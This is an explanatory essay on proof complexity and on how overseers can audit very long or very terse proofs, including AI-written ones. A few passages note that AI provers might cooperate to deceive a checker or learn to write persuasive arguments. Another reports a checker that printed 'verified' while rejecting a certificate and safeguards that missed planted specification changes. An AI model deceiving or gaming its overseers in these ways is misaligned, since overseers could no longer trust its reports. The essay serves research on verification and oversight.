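The definitions don't shorten the proof overall until there are eight holes. Cook's proof grows with the fourth power of n. *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (Grosof, Zhang and Heule, 2022) reduced this to the third power in DRAT, the standard format for SAT solvers' proofs.

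The extra rule is safe only if each defined variable is new. Otherwise one could "define" P(1, 1) and P(1, 2) as false, then prove in two more steps that two pigeons don't fit into two holes. A program can check that a variable is new by searching the earlier lines, whatever the variable means. A person who knows that Q describes moving pigeons between holes can check one round and see that the others work the same way. Without that explanation, a person reading the 20-hole proof would face 2,660 unexplained variables.

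### Counting without definitions

The most obvious way to avoid trusting Cook's definitions is to write them out in full wherever they are used, which requires a system whose lines can be more complicated than clauses. In a *Frege system*, the usual textbook form of propositional logic, a line can be any formula, and each new line follows from earlier ones by one of a short list of rules.

Writing out the definitions there is impractical because every Q contains three variables from the round before, so the formulas triple in length each round. With 20 holes there are 19 rounds, and a single variable from the last round expands to 3¹⁹ (over a billion) occurrences of the original variables.

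Buss (1987), in *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle*, found polynomial-size Frege proofs of the principle that don't use definitions. Their formulas count in binary how many statements in a list are true, which lets the proofs compare the number of pigeons with the number of holes. Together with Haken's theorem, this shows that Frege proofs can be exponentially shorter than resolution proofs.

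The proof looks much more familiar in a system designed for arithmetic. The lecture notes *Boolean Satisfiability* (Hirsch, 2026) include a short proof in *cutting planes*, where each line is an inequality between whole-number expressions and a variable is 1 if true and 0 if false. Each of the n + 1 pigeons has at least one hole, so the sum of all the variables is at least n + 1. Each of the n holes has at most one pigeon, so the same sum is at most n.

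Deriving the limit of one pigeon per hole takes one extra rule, because the original clauses only restrict pairs of pigeons. If a + b, a + c and b + c are each at most 1, adding them gives 2(a + b + c) ≤ 3, so a + b + c is at most 1.5. The sum is a whole number, so it can be rounded down to at most 1. An overseer who accepts this rounding rule gets a short proof close to what a person would write.

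The chessboard puzzle is hard for resolution for much the same reason. In *On Resolution Complexity of Matching Principles*, Dantchev proved a tight lower bound for the mutilated board, exponential in its side length. This bound is consistent with the enormous proof that Bryant and colleagues got from a standard solver. The difficulty extends beyond puzzles. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) shows that the familiar law (xy)z = x(yz) is hard to prove by resolution and in Frege systems that limit how deeply formulas can nest.

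### Which of these questions 2026 has settled

Nobody knows whether definitions can ever make a proof exponentially shorter than the shortest ordinary Frege proof. Showing that they can would require a tautology whose Frege proofs are all very long. *Proof Complexity of Linear Logics* (2026) reports that no known technique has found one, despite decades of research.

Researchers using AI have since made progress on weaker systems. Braun (2026) worked with Claude and GPT models on *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, which is about resolution over parities. A line of a proof in this system can list alternatives such as "an odd number of x, y and z are true". Braun proved that such proofs also need exponentially many lines for a version of the pigeonhole principle that gives each hole a binary label. The proof assistant Lean has checked the main results.

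The explicit bound starts at 2³² holes, about 4.3 billion. At that size, a proof needs more than e¹²⁸ lines, or about 4 × 10⁵⁵, and the formula alone has about 4 × 10²⁸ clauses. The theorem establishes how proofs grow as the problem gets larger, but it gives no useful minimum proof length for a problem that would fit on a computer.

Pang's *A Degree–Size Relation for Resolution over Polynomials* (2026) extended Braun's method to a broader family of systems, again with AI help. Conneryd's *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (2026) then used Pang's result to prove a bound for Frege proofs whose formulas can count modulo a prime but have only two levels of nesting. The ideas for the proofs came mainly from ChatGPT-6 Astra and ChatGPT-6.1 Sol.

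The same problem for any fixed number of levels was still open as of Conneryd's paper of 30 October. Krajíček (2026), in *Pseudo-solutions of polynomial systems*, traces it back more than thirty years. Conneryd showed that Pang's method can't settle it using the random formulas in the new result, because they are slightly too easy to refute. Unrestricted Frege systems are even stronger, so the question about definitions also remains open.

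Whether NP equals coNP also remains open. Proving that the two classes differ would also prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly. After OpenAI and Anthropic had proved an algebraic analogue, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* on 25 November that he expected a proof of P ≠ NP before long, but there wasn't one yet.

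### How much a proof grows without its lemmas

Lemmas can shorten proofs by far more than an exponential amount once the proofs can use "for all" and "there exists". The logician Gerhard Gentzen studied lemmas in the 1930s through the *cut* rule, which allows a lemma to be proved, used to prove something else, and left out of the conclusion. His method, called *cut elimination*, removes every cut from a proof in first-order logic, the standard logic of statements about individual objects.

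Every formula in a proof without cuts is a piece of the statement being proved, apart from the particular objects the formula mentions. This helps an auditor, who never meets an unfamiliar concept, but the proof can be long.

Suppose we know only that 0 has some property and that whenever x has it, so does x + 1. We can prove that 65,536 has the property by starting at 0 and applying the second fact 65,536 times. An overseer who wrongly rejected one correct step in ten thousand would reject that proof more than 99% of the time.

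A definition cuts the repetition to 16 applications. Call k *strong* if adding 2ᵏ to any number with the property gives another number with the property. Zero is strong, because 2⁰ is 1. If k is strong, so is k + 1, because adding 2ᵏ⁺¹ is the same as adding 2ᵏ twice. Applying this step 16 times shows that 16 is strong, and adding 2¹⁶ to 0 gives 65,536.

The same trick works on strong numbers. A number k is *superstrong* if adding 2ᵏ to any strong number gives a strong number. Four applications show that 4 is superstrong, so 2⁴ = 16 is strong, and the rest follows as before. With one more definition of the same kind, four applications are enough to reach 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which has 19,729 digits.

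In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently used examples of this sort to show how much cut elimination can lengthen a proof. Their theorems have proofs that grow modestly with n, but without lemmas the proofs grow like a tower of n twos, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on. A tower of four twos is 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits. In propositional logic, which has no "for all", removing cuts lengthens a proof at most exponentially.

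The short proof uses no new axioms, so an overseer who trusts the logic doesn't have to trust anything else. But each definition is harder to grasp than the one before. Calling a number *strong* makes a claim about all numbers with the property, and calling it *superstrong* makes a claim about all strong numbers. A reader who can't follow the third level can't check the long proof instead, because nobody could write it down.

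### What stronger axioms buy

Ordinary induction would prove the last example for every number at once, but it is an additional principle that doesn't follow from the two facts about the property. In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced that moving to a stronger logic can shorten some proofs by more than any computable function chosen in advance, an effect known as *speed-up*.

A short statement can be provable but have no short proof. Let S be a consistent system that can do basic arithmetic, and take the sentence "This sentence has no proof in S with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If S had such a proof, S could also prove that the proof exists and that the sentence is therefore false, which would make S inconsistent. So the sentence is true, and any proof of it in S must have at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. Such a proof does exist, because S can prove the sentence by checking that no shorter string is a proof.

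The argument that the sentence is true took only a few lines because it assumed that S is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that S can't prove its own consistency. Adding that consistency as an axiom gives a slightly stronger system, in which the proof is short. Someone who already believes everything S proves has little reason to object to the new axiom, but a program that checks proofs in S will reject a proof that uses it.

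George Boolos gave an example without self-reference in "A Curious Inference" (1987). It concerns a function f with these rules, where all the numbers start from 1:

- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

The first row of the function doubles x, the second gives 2ˣ, and the third gives a tower of x twos. In the fourth row, f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. Boolos then assumes that 1 has some property and that x + 1 has it whenever x does, and concludes that f(5, 5) has it.

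The conclusion follows in first-order logic, but Boolos showed that the number of symbols in any derivation in a standard system is at least the value of an exponential tower of 65,536 twos. In second-order logic, which also allows statements about all sets of numbers, the proof takes about a page. It defines the smallest set that contains 1 and is closed under adding 1, shows that applying f to members of that set always gives another member, and concludes that f(5, 5) belongs to it.

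Here the overseer has to accept a principle about which sets exist. Most mathematicians use it without hesitation. Boolos took the fact that people easily recognise the inference as evidence that human reasoning doesn't consist of first-order derivations. A checker limited to first-order logic could never finish auditing the inference, though a logic student can verify it in an afternoon.

In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu and Jia (2025) apply speed-up results to machine-written proofs and find it plausible that AI provers are producing proofs that no one can compress much. The speed-up theorems offer little support for this, because they concern the shortest possible proofs of particular statements. A prover that finds a long proof of some other statement may have missed a short one.

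### Why short proofs are expensive to find

A prover may miss a short proof because finding one can be extremely hard. A proof system is *automatable* if an algorithm can find a proof of any tautology in time polynomial in the size of the formula and its shortest proof. Atserias and Müller (2019) proved in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* that resolution is not automatable unless P = NP.

Their argument turns a search for short proofs into a way of solving any problem in NP. They start with a list of clauses F and the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values satisfies all of them. They then build a second list of clauses that encodes the claim that F has a resolution refutation of a certain length.

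If an assignment satisfies F, then F has no refutation, so the second list is contradictory. The second list also has a short refutation, which uses the assignment to trace a path of false clauses back from the last line of the supposed refutation of F. The path ends at a clause of F, which cannot be false because the assignment satisfies it. If no assignment satisfies F, Atserias and Müller showed that a suitable version of the second list has no short refutation. An algorithm that reliably found short resolution proofs would therefore reveal whether F can be satisfied.

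A short refutation of the second list even contains a hidden satisfying assignment for F. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) studies how efficiently an algorithm can extract that assignment. Its new algorithm also leads to a proof of Atserias and Müller's lower bound in a Frege system with a fixed limit on nesting, which is much weaker than the systems used in earlier proofs.

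The hardness result assumes P ≠ NP, which is unproved, and concerns only the worst case, so an AI system may still find short proofs of the statements people care about. But the result does mean that demanding brevity can add far more work for the prover than it removes for the overseer, and that a prover's failure to shorten an argument is poor evidence that the argument is padded. The overseer can't count on being able to shorten the argument either, since a long resolution proof may not help much in finding a short one.

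### When an overseer can refuse a stronger rule

If the overseer's preferred system p-simulates the prover's, the prover can write a proof in its own system and then translate it into the overseer's. The translated proof is at most polynomially longer, and the overseer can check it without having to accept the prover's unfamiliar rules.

A theorem of Reckhow's, which Conneryd uses, shows that a proof in one Frege system can be translated into any other with at most a polynomial increase in length. A reviewer who distrusts one textbook's rules can therefore ask for a proof in another's without risking an exponential increase. Extended resolution also p-simulates Frege systems, so a checker that can only resolve clauses and recognise new variables can audit translated proofs from any of them. No such translation exists from extended resolution back to plain resolution, because the pigeonhole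 principle has polynomial-length proofs in extended resolution but requires exponentially long ones in plain resolution.

Polynomial growth may still be inconvenient, since a translation that squares the size of a proof would turn a million lines into a trillion. Within one system, a shorter proof is usually quicker to check. But a line that refers to many others can take longer to check, which would explain why Bryant and colleagues' compact proofs were slow to check. Length is an even weaker guide to checking time for probabilistically checkable proofs, because a checker reads only a few places in them.

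Neither translation nor shortening helps if the formal statement is wrong. The 4,221 clauses for 20 holes express the pigeonhole principle only if someone has written them correctly, and an additional clause placing two pigeons in the same hole would make the refutation very short. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, raises the possibility that Lean verified a different theorem from the intended one in OpenAI's recent proofs. A person has to compare the formal statement with the intended claim, which takes as long for a short proof as for a long one.

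### Informal arguments and human readers

Lower bounds apply only to proofs that stay within a particular set of rules. Arguments in ordinary language aren't restricted this way and can introduce definitions, count, use induction and refer to sets. Haken's theorem therefore gives no reason to expect an informal argument for the pigeonhole principle to be long. An AI system that gives a person thousands of cases instead of a counting argument has chosen a poor argument.

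Formal length is also an unreliable guide to how hard people find a step. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, describes an attempt to formalize a well-known proof about randomised algorithms. The hard part for people is a probability argument, which Claude formalized without much trouble. But Lean required separate treatment of short inputs, because an inequality that the paper version assumes fails for them.

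The main obstacle was a fact too obvious to state in the informal proof: if a program can run one test quickly, it can also combine a few bits, run the test several times and report whether any run succeeded. Formalizing this for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, was very complicated. An auditor who divided their time by formal length would spend most of it on a step that no human reader doubts.

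Many arguments that AI overseers need to assess have no formal version. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, expects many arguments about AI systems to be informal or probabilistic, such as estimates of how often rare failures occur. It asks researchers to find a way for machines to check these arguments, possibly without people being able to understand them. Until someone defines the rules for this checking, there is no shortest proof to compare such an argument with.

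## Proofs made longer so that they are cheaper to check

Extra length can make a proof easier to check when it saves the checker from having to search. For example, a SAT solver that finds values satisfying a set of clauses can list them, and anyone can check the list. If the solver reports that no such values exist, it has no values to list, but it can write a *certificate*, a record that lets a program confirm the result without redoing the solver's search.

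### Adding hints

The standard DRAT format lists the derived clauses in order but doesn't say which earlier clauses justify each one. The LRAT format adds that information as hints. Baek, Carneiro and Heule (2021), in *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication*, compare the two on a problem with eight clauses about four variables, a, b, c and d. Three of the clauses matter for the first step:

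- Clause 1: a or b or not c
- Clause 3: b or c or not d
- Clause 6: a or c or d

The solver derives "a or b" from these clauses. The DRAT line is `1 2 0`, where 1 and 2 stand for a and b, and 0 marks the end. The LRAT line is `9 1 2 0 1 6 3 0`, where 9 is the new clause's number and the numbers after the first 0 are the clauses to use, in that order.

To check the step, suppose that a and b are both false. Then clause 1 makes c false and clause 6 makes d true, which violates clause 3. So a or b must be true. An LRAT checker only looks up these three clauses, but a DRAT checker has to find them among all the clauses it currently holds. That search is fast with eight clauses but slow with a million. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016), which introduced LRAT, notes that confirming a single new clause can take thousands of such deductions, and that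 finding the clauses to use takes the most work. In the audit formula, hints add a little reading and remove the gaps.

According to Baek and colleagues, checking a DRAT proof typically takes about twice as long as solving the original problem, while the time to check an LRAT proof is negligible by comparison. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, measured the effect with GRIT, a predecessor of LRAT with the same kind of hints. Their program checked 280 hinted proofs in 14 minutes, while the standard DRAT checker, drat-trim, needed 30 hours for the versions without hints. They also wrote a working GRIT checker in 25 lines of Python, which is short enough for a person to audit.

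In that experiment, a modified version of drat-trim found the hints in a separate pass that took 78 hours, so the total computation increased. The advantage is that nobody has to trust the program that finds the hints, because a wrong hint can only make the final check fail.

A solver can also record hints as it derives each clause. Baek and colleagues changed one solver to do this for its most common kinds of step. It ran about 6% slower, but the median time needed to fill in the remaining hints and produce an LRAT proof fell by 84%. The solver can now write LRAT directly. *Happy Ending* (2024), which proves that any 30 points with no three on a line include the corners of an empty hexagon, describes using this feature to send the solver's output straight to a checker while the solver was still running. This added little time and avoided the need to store the long proof.

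Proofs also get longer when they include instructions to delete clauses that no later step needs. These instructions don't prove anything, but they give the checker less to store and search. In the GRIT experiments, deletion alone made a formally verified checker more than ten times faster on the larger proofs.

Hints also let a checker work on many steps at once. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, write an LRAT checker and a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a certificate for a satisfiable formula. On proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes, this checker matched the speed of the fastest unverified checker when both used one processor thread, and took 38% of that checker's time when it used eight. Philipp also found soundness defects in five solvers and three proof checkers, including drat-trim. A checker that doesn't have to search can be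 a simpler program, with fewer places where such defects could occur.

### A 200-terabyte proof

The best-known very long certificate concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups with no triple in either, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 can't. The claim about 7,824 is easy to audit, because a program can check a suitable division in a second, but the claim about 7,825 covers all 2⁷⁸²⁵ possible divisions.

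Heule and colleagues used one variable per number to record its group, and two clauses per triple to keep its three numbers from all being in the same group. They split the problem into a million cases and solved them in about two days on 800 processor cores. The DRAT proof took up almost 200 terabytes. A person reading 1,500 characters a minute would need about 250,000 years to read it and would learn little. Heule and colleagues describe such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view.

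A program checked the certificate in about 16,000 CPU hours, less than half the 35,000 needed for solving. As with the chessboard search, no single line would reveal a missing case, so the certificate includes a separate proof that the million cases cover every possibility.

The proof was too large to share even after compression to 14 terabytes, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file that records only how they split the cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the full proof in about 13,000 CPU hours and then check it in another 16,000. The published file is about 3,000 times smaller than the uncompressed proof, but regenerating the proof nearly doubles the computing time an audit takes.

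Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp rebuilt the proof at 175 terabytes, added hints that lengthened it to 389 terabytes, and checked the result with a formally verified program. This took 2,608 CPU days, almost four times as long as the original check. The hints made the checking simple enough to verify formally, but the program was slow, partly because of how it stored sets.

Better programs have since reduced the checking time. The paper that introduced LRAT compares two verified checkers on the part of the Pythagorean proof that simplifies the original clauses. One took over eight minutes and the other less than nine seconds. The quality of the checking program can therefore matter as much as the format of the proof.

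### Checking a few random places

Even with hints, these programs check every step that the conclusion depends on. Checking a random sample would take much less work, but it would usually miss a lone error, like the single clash in the conference schedule. In a proof of 1,000 steps, checking ten at random finds a single wrong step 1% of the time, but if 100 steps were wrong, it would find at least one of them 65% of the time. Sampling would work if there were a way to make a single error show up in many places.

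By the PCP theorem, named after *probabilistically checkable proofs*, a writer can turn any formal proof into a new text, at most polynomially longer, that a program can check by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The program always accepts a correctly rewritten proof of a true claim. If the claim is false, the program rejects with probability at least one half, whatever the text contains. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) notes that as few as three bits are enough for a meaningful check.

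As with Freivalds' check, repetition makes up for the low detection rate. A false claim passes ten independent checks less than once in 1,000 tries, and twenty checks less than once in a million. The writer must finalize the text before the program chooses where to look, and the program must still read the claim in full.

### How one error spreads

The encoding relies on the fact from school algebra that a polynomial of degree at most 999 can be zero at no more than 999 points unless it is zero everywhere. Suppose we label each step of a 1,000-step proof with 0 if it is valid and 1 if it isn't. There is such a polynomial that takes these values at the points 1 to 1,000. If every step is valid, the polynomial is zero everywhere. If exactly one step is wrong, it is zero at the points for the 999 valid steps and nowhere else.

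Now suppose we do the arithmetic modulo the prime 1,000,003 and write out the polynomial's value at each of the 1,000,003 possible points. This table is about a thousand times longer than the list of labels. But if one step is bad, 99.9% of the table's entries are non-zero, so reading one random entry reveals the error 99.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for reading one random label.

A dishonest writer could simply fill the table with zeros, so the checker has to connect the entries to the proof itself. Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, show how to do this for resolution proofs. They turn each clause into a formula that equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. For example, "x or y" becomes

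1 − (1 − x)(1 − y).

If A and B are the formulas for two earlier clauses and C is the formula for a clause derived from them, the step is valid exactly when

A × B × (1 − C) = 0

for every combination of truth values. If some combination makes A and B true but C false, the product is 1. These formulas use only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so a checker can also evaluate them at values that aren't truth values, such as x = 5. It can therefore test the rules at random points, where one bad step affects almost every result.

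The checker also has to check that the encoded proof is a polynomial of low degree. Otherwise the writer could choose each entry separately to make the equations work. A *low-degree test* reads entries along random lines through the table and checks that the entries on each line fit a low-degree polynomial. A table that differs from every such polynomial in many places will probably fail. One that differs in only a few places may pass, but the checker is unlikely to read those places later. Reducing the number of bits the checker reads to a constant takes further layers of encoding, which make the checker's own calculations checkable in the same way.

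Czerner and colleagues avoid writing out the enormous table by having provers calculate entries when the checker queries them. The checker's running time grows linearly with the size of the original formula and logarithmically with the length of the proof. In tests on formulas with up to 250 variables and 1,688 clauses, the checker was several orders of magnitude faster than a conventional one. However, the provers took about 150 times as long as an ordinary solver.

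Unlike a written table, a prover can adapt its answers after seeing the checker's questions. The protocol therefore needs two provers that don't communicate, or one that answers some questions without using its memory of earlier ones. The checker can't confirm either condition, so Czerner and colleagues say such protocols are suitable for safety but not for security. That is a serious weakness if an overseer worries that AI systems might cooperate to deceive it.

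### What these checks leave out

The PCP theorem applies only to claims with a precise mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast these with an AI-written contract, where people have to judge whether each passage is right. They point out that the theorem fails for computations that can consult an arbitrary *oracle*, a source of answers that the checker can query but can't look inside. The encoding has to evaluate a formula at values such as x = 5, and a person's opinion of a contract doesn't provide such a formula. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore make two AI systems compete, while *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-prover protocols for computations that consult an oracle.

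A rewritten proof also explains nothing to a human reader, who can't learn why a theorem is true from a few bits of a table of polynomial values. *Zero-knowledge proofs* go further and hide the argument on purpose. As *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains, they can make experts statistically certain that someone has a proof of a famous conjecture while revealing nothing about the proof except an upper bound on its length.

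A reader who wants an explanation may do better with a short proof that can be expanded where necessary, as in the protocol of Zhang and colleagues. *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (Carré, Gabriel and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar scheme for mathematics, in which readers can keep questioning a step until it is detailed enough for a program to settle the dispute. Deposits and fees discourage authors from publishing bad proofs and readers from asking about trivial details. Most of the long proof never has to be written, but an error will go undetected if nobody questions the step that contains it.

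As with any formal proof, someone still has to check the statement being proved. For the Pythagorean proof, Heule and colleagues translated the problem into clauses with a 19-line program, which they kept short so that people could check it by hand. Philipp also relies on people to review the formal specifications.

The software around the checker also needs auditing. Philipp found that an LRAT checker could print "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate and still pass formal verification, because the specification didn't yet cover the printed verdict. In later trials with planted defects, the checkers rejected all five false certificates, but the surrounding safeguards initially missed two of three unauthorised specification changes and all seven tests that checked nothing.

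A certificate may also prove something other than what the overseer wants to know. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes "proofs of inference", which certify that a given AI model produced a given output. Such a proof would be valid even if the output were wrong.

### Training models to prove their answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes AI models trained to prove their answers correct to a fixed program, called a verifier. It calls these *Self-Proving models*. The model gives an answer and then responds to questions from the verifier. People design the verifier by hand for each type of problem, and they must prove that it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, even if the prover knows how the verifier works and has unlimited computing power. The work appeared at NeurIPS 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case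 Guarantees for LLMs*.

The greatest common divisor of two numbers shows how a longer answer can be easier to check. A model might say that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. Dividing both numbers by 21 shows that it is a common divisor, but not that it is the greatest. If the model adds the numbers −3 and 7, the verifier can confirm that

−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to calculate greatest common divisors and prove its answers. For example, 21 divides both 1,071 and 462, and 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must therefore also divide 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21.

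They propose two training methods. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates records of exchanges in which a prover convinced the verifier. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model generates its own attempts to convince the verifier and learns from those that succeed. The second method doesn't need example proofs, but the model must sometimes succeed in order to learn.

Training affects how often the model can prove a correct answer, but it can't weaken the verifier's guarantee. Suppose s is 1%, and a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and can prove 800 of those answers. The verifier accepts the 800 proved answers and, on average, at most one of the 100 wrong ones. It also rejects the 100 correct answers that the model couldn't prove, so a rejection doesn't mean an answer is wrong.

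Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their second method. But the program that gives the reward often only compares the model's final answer with a known correct one. That can make the model more accurate, but it doesn't help a user check the answer to a question whose answer nobody knows. Zhang and colleagues point out that a Self-Proving model has to convince the verifier of each answer when someone uses it.

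## Exhaustive case analysis and short conceptual proofs in mathematics

Mathematicians had trouble auditing both enormous case analyses and very terse arguments long before AI systems wrote either. For a few famous proofs, we know who checked what and how long it took.

### The four colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this in 1976 by considering the smallest map that would need a fifth colour. They showed that such a map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a fixed list, but also that it can't contain any of them. Each arrangement could be replaced with something smaller, and any four-colouring of the smaller map would lead to one for the original. The list had 1,936 arrangements, according to Yu and Jia, and a computer worked on them for more than a thousand hours.

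As with the chessboard search, the greater risk is a missing case. Appel and Haken ruled out missing cases largely by hand. They gave each region a charge based on its number of neighbours, chosen so that the total was always positive. They then used hundreds of rules to move charge between nearby regions without changing the total, so some region must end up with a positive charge. They had to show that this happens only near an arrangement on the list.

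This hand-written part caused much of the trouble, although critics worried mostly about the computer. Ulrich Schmidt checked about 40% of the hand-written part for a 1981 master's thesis and found a significant error. Appel and Haken corrected that error and several others in a 1989 book.

In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify the proof and soon gave up. They found it easier to write a new one, which they published in 1997. It uses the same method but has only 633 arrangements and 32 rules for moving charge. They estimated that a person could check the part about charges in a few months and that a computer could check it in about 20 minutes.

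Georges Gonthier, working partly with Benjamin Werner, completed a formal version of this proof in the proof assistant Coq in 2005. The formal version is about 60,000 lines long and covers the computer programs as well as the mathematics. An overseer still has to trust Coq itself. Yu and Jia mention a bug in the early 2010s that briefly let Coq certify false theorems.

### The Kepler conjecture

Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no packing of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. In 1998, Thomas Hales, working with Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof that consisted of about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned 12 referees. After about four years, they were 99% certain that the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had "run out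 of energy to devote to the problem."

Hales responded by starting Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof, which he and more than 20 collaborators finished in 2014. Yu and Jia put the result at roughly half a million lines of code, which expand to hundreds of millions of basic logical steps. They estimate that a person reading a thousand steps an hour would need centuries to finish. The longer proof spared the referees a task they couldn't complete, but it took Hales and his collaborators more than a decade to produce. The work also uncovered errors in the original proof, and Hales and colleagues published a list of them in 2010.

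Even when a proof has been checked this carefully, a person still has to audit whether the formal statement matches the intended one. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) discusses an objection to the formal statement, which limits the density inside a ball of radius r to π/√18 + c/r, where c can be different for each packing. The objection is that the intended statement needs a single c for all packings. But c is fixed for any one packing, so c/r goes to zero as r grows, and the formal statement still implies Kepler's limit on density in the whole of space.

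### Perelman's preprints

Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture posed the opposite problem. The conjecture is that a finite three-dimensional space without edges can be stretched and bent into a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Perelman posted three short preprints in which he used Ricci flow, a process that gradually smooths out a space's curvature, and also sketched a proof of the more general geometrization conjecture.

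The preprints left many details to the reader, and three pairs of mathematicians wrote much longer accounts. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott annotated the first two preprints, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu covered both conjectures, and John Morgan and Gang Tian wrote a book on the Poincaré conjecture.

| Work | Date | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Perelman's first preprint | November 2002 | 39 |
| Perelman's second preprint | March 2003 | 22 |
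| Perelman's third preprint | July 2003 | 7 |
| Kleiner and Lott | Posted May 2006, published 2008 | 269 |
| Cao and Zhu | June 2006 | 328 |
| Morgan and Tian | Posted July 2006, published 2007 | Over 500 |

Kleiner and Lott needed more than four times as many pages to explain Perelman's 61. They found some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but all of them could be repaired with Perelman's own methods. In the audit formula, the reading term was tiny, but filling the gaps took specialists about three years. Later readers could use the completed accounts instead of filling the gaps themselves.

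Writing out the missing steps can also introduce new mistakes. In 2015 Abbas Bahri found a counterexample to a theorem in Morgan and Tian's book. The cause was a miscalculated equation in a part of the argument that Perelman's shorter text had left out. Morgan and Tian corrected it.

### Must a person be able to take in a proof?

Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem started a philosophical argument about what a proof has to do for its reader. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that proofs are normally *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can read and understand them in full. Nobody could do that with the computer's part of this proof. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem meant accepting something like an experiment as part of mathematics.

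Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician so brilliant that colleagues eventually accept "Simon says" as a justification. But people had reasons to trust a computer that they lacked for Simon, including knowledge of its program. Such reasons are weaker for an AI system that writes its own arguments and may have learned to make them persuasive.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people find out whether it is correct, and isn't part of what makes it a proof. On this view, a computer only adds another way of checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that mathematicians already relied on long calculations, and on assumptions about whoever performed them, so the proof of the four colour theorem introduced nothing new. Some proofs written by hand are also too long for one person to take in. The classification of finite simple groups,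 for example, fills about 10,000 journal pages.

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "surveyable", which O. Bradley Bassler separated in 2006. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can follow each step, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp how the whole works. A long case analysis may have easy steps but no overall pattern that a reader can remember. Experts could grasp the plan in Perelman's preprints long before anyone had checked all the steps. An auditor who only wants to know whether the theorem is true needs the steps to be right, but understanding the plan helps the auditor notice when one is missing.

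Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a different argument in 1979, aimed at formal proofs that programs are correct. They held that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because many people read, question, simplify, teach and use it. A long mechanical verification that nobody wants to read doesn't go through this process. Kallel and El Louadi think this argument still holds despite the later success of proof assistants, because those tools establish only that a proof's steps are valid.

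They also build on a point James Fetzer made in 1988 to explain why a person always has to compare the formal statement with the intended claim. To make the comparison by machine, someone would first have to write the informal question formally, and that version would need the same check.

The history of these proofs gives both sides some support. Mathematicians came to accept Perelman's work through the kind of reading and rewriting that De Millo and colleagues describe. But the part of the four colour proof that people were supposed to be able to read deterred almost everyone who might have checked it, and machines checked it better than people did.

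Yu and Jia propose a compromise that gives each reader an abridged version of a proof to fit a chosen limit on time and effort. The abridged version replaces deeply nested parts with cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if the hidden text changes. A hash can show that a hidden part hasn't been altered since the proof was published, but not that it was correct, so the hidden part still needs some other check.

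### A rewritten AI proof

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* shows that, for some fixed δ > 0, arbitrarily large sets of n points can have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs. OpenAI (2026) had outside mathematicians check the proof, and nine of them also published their own shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

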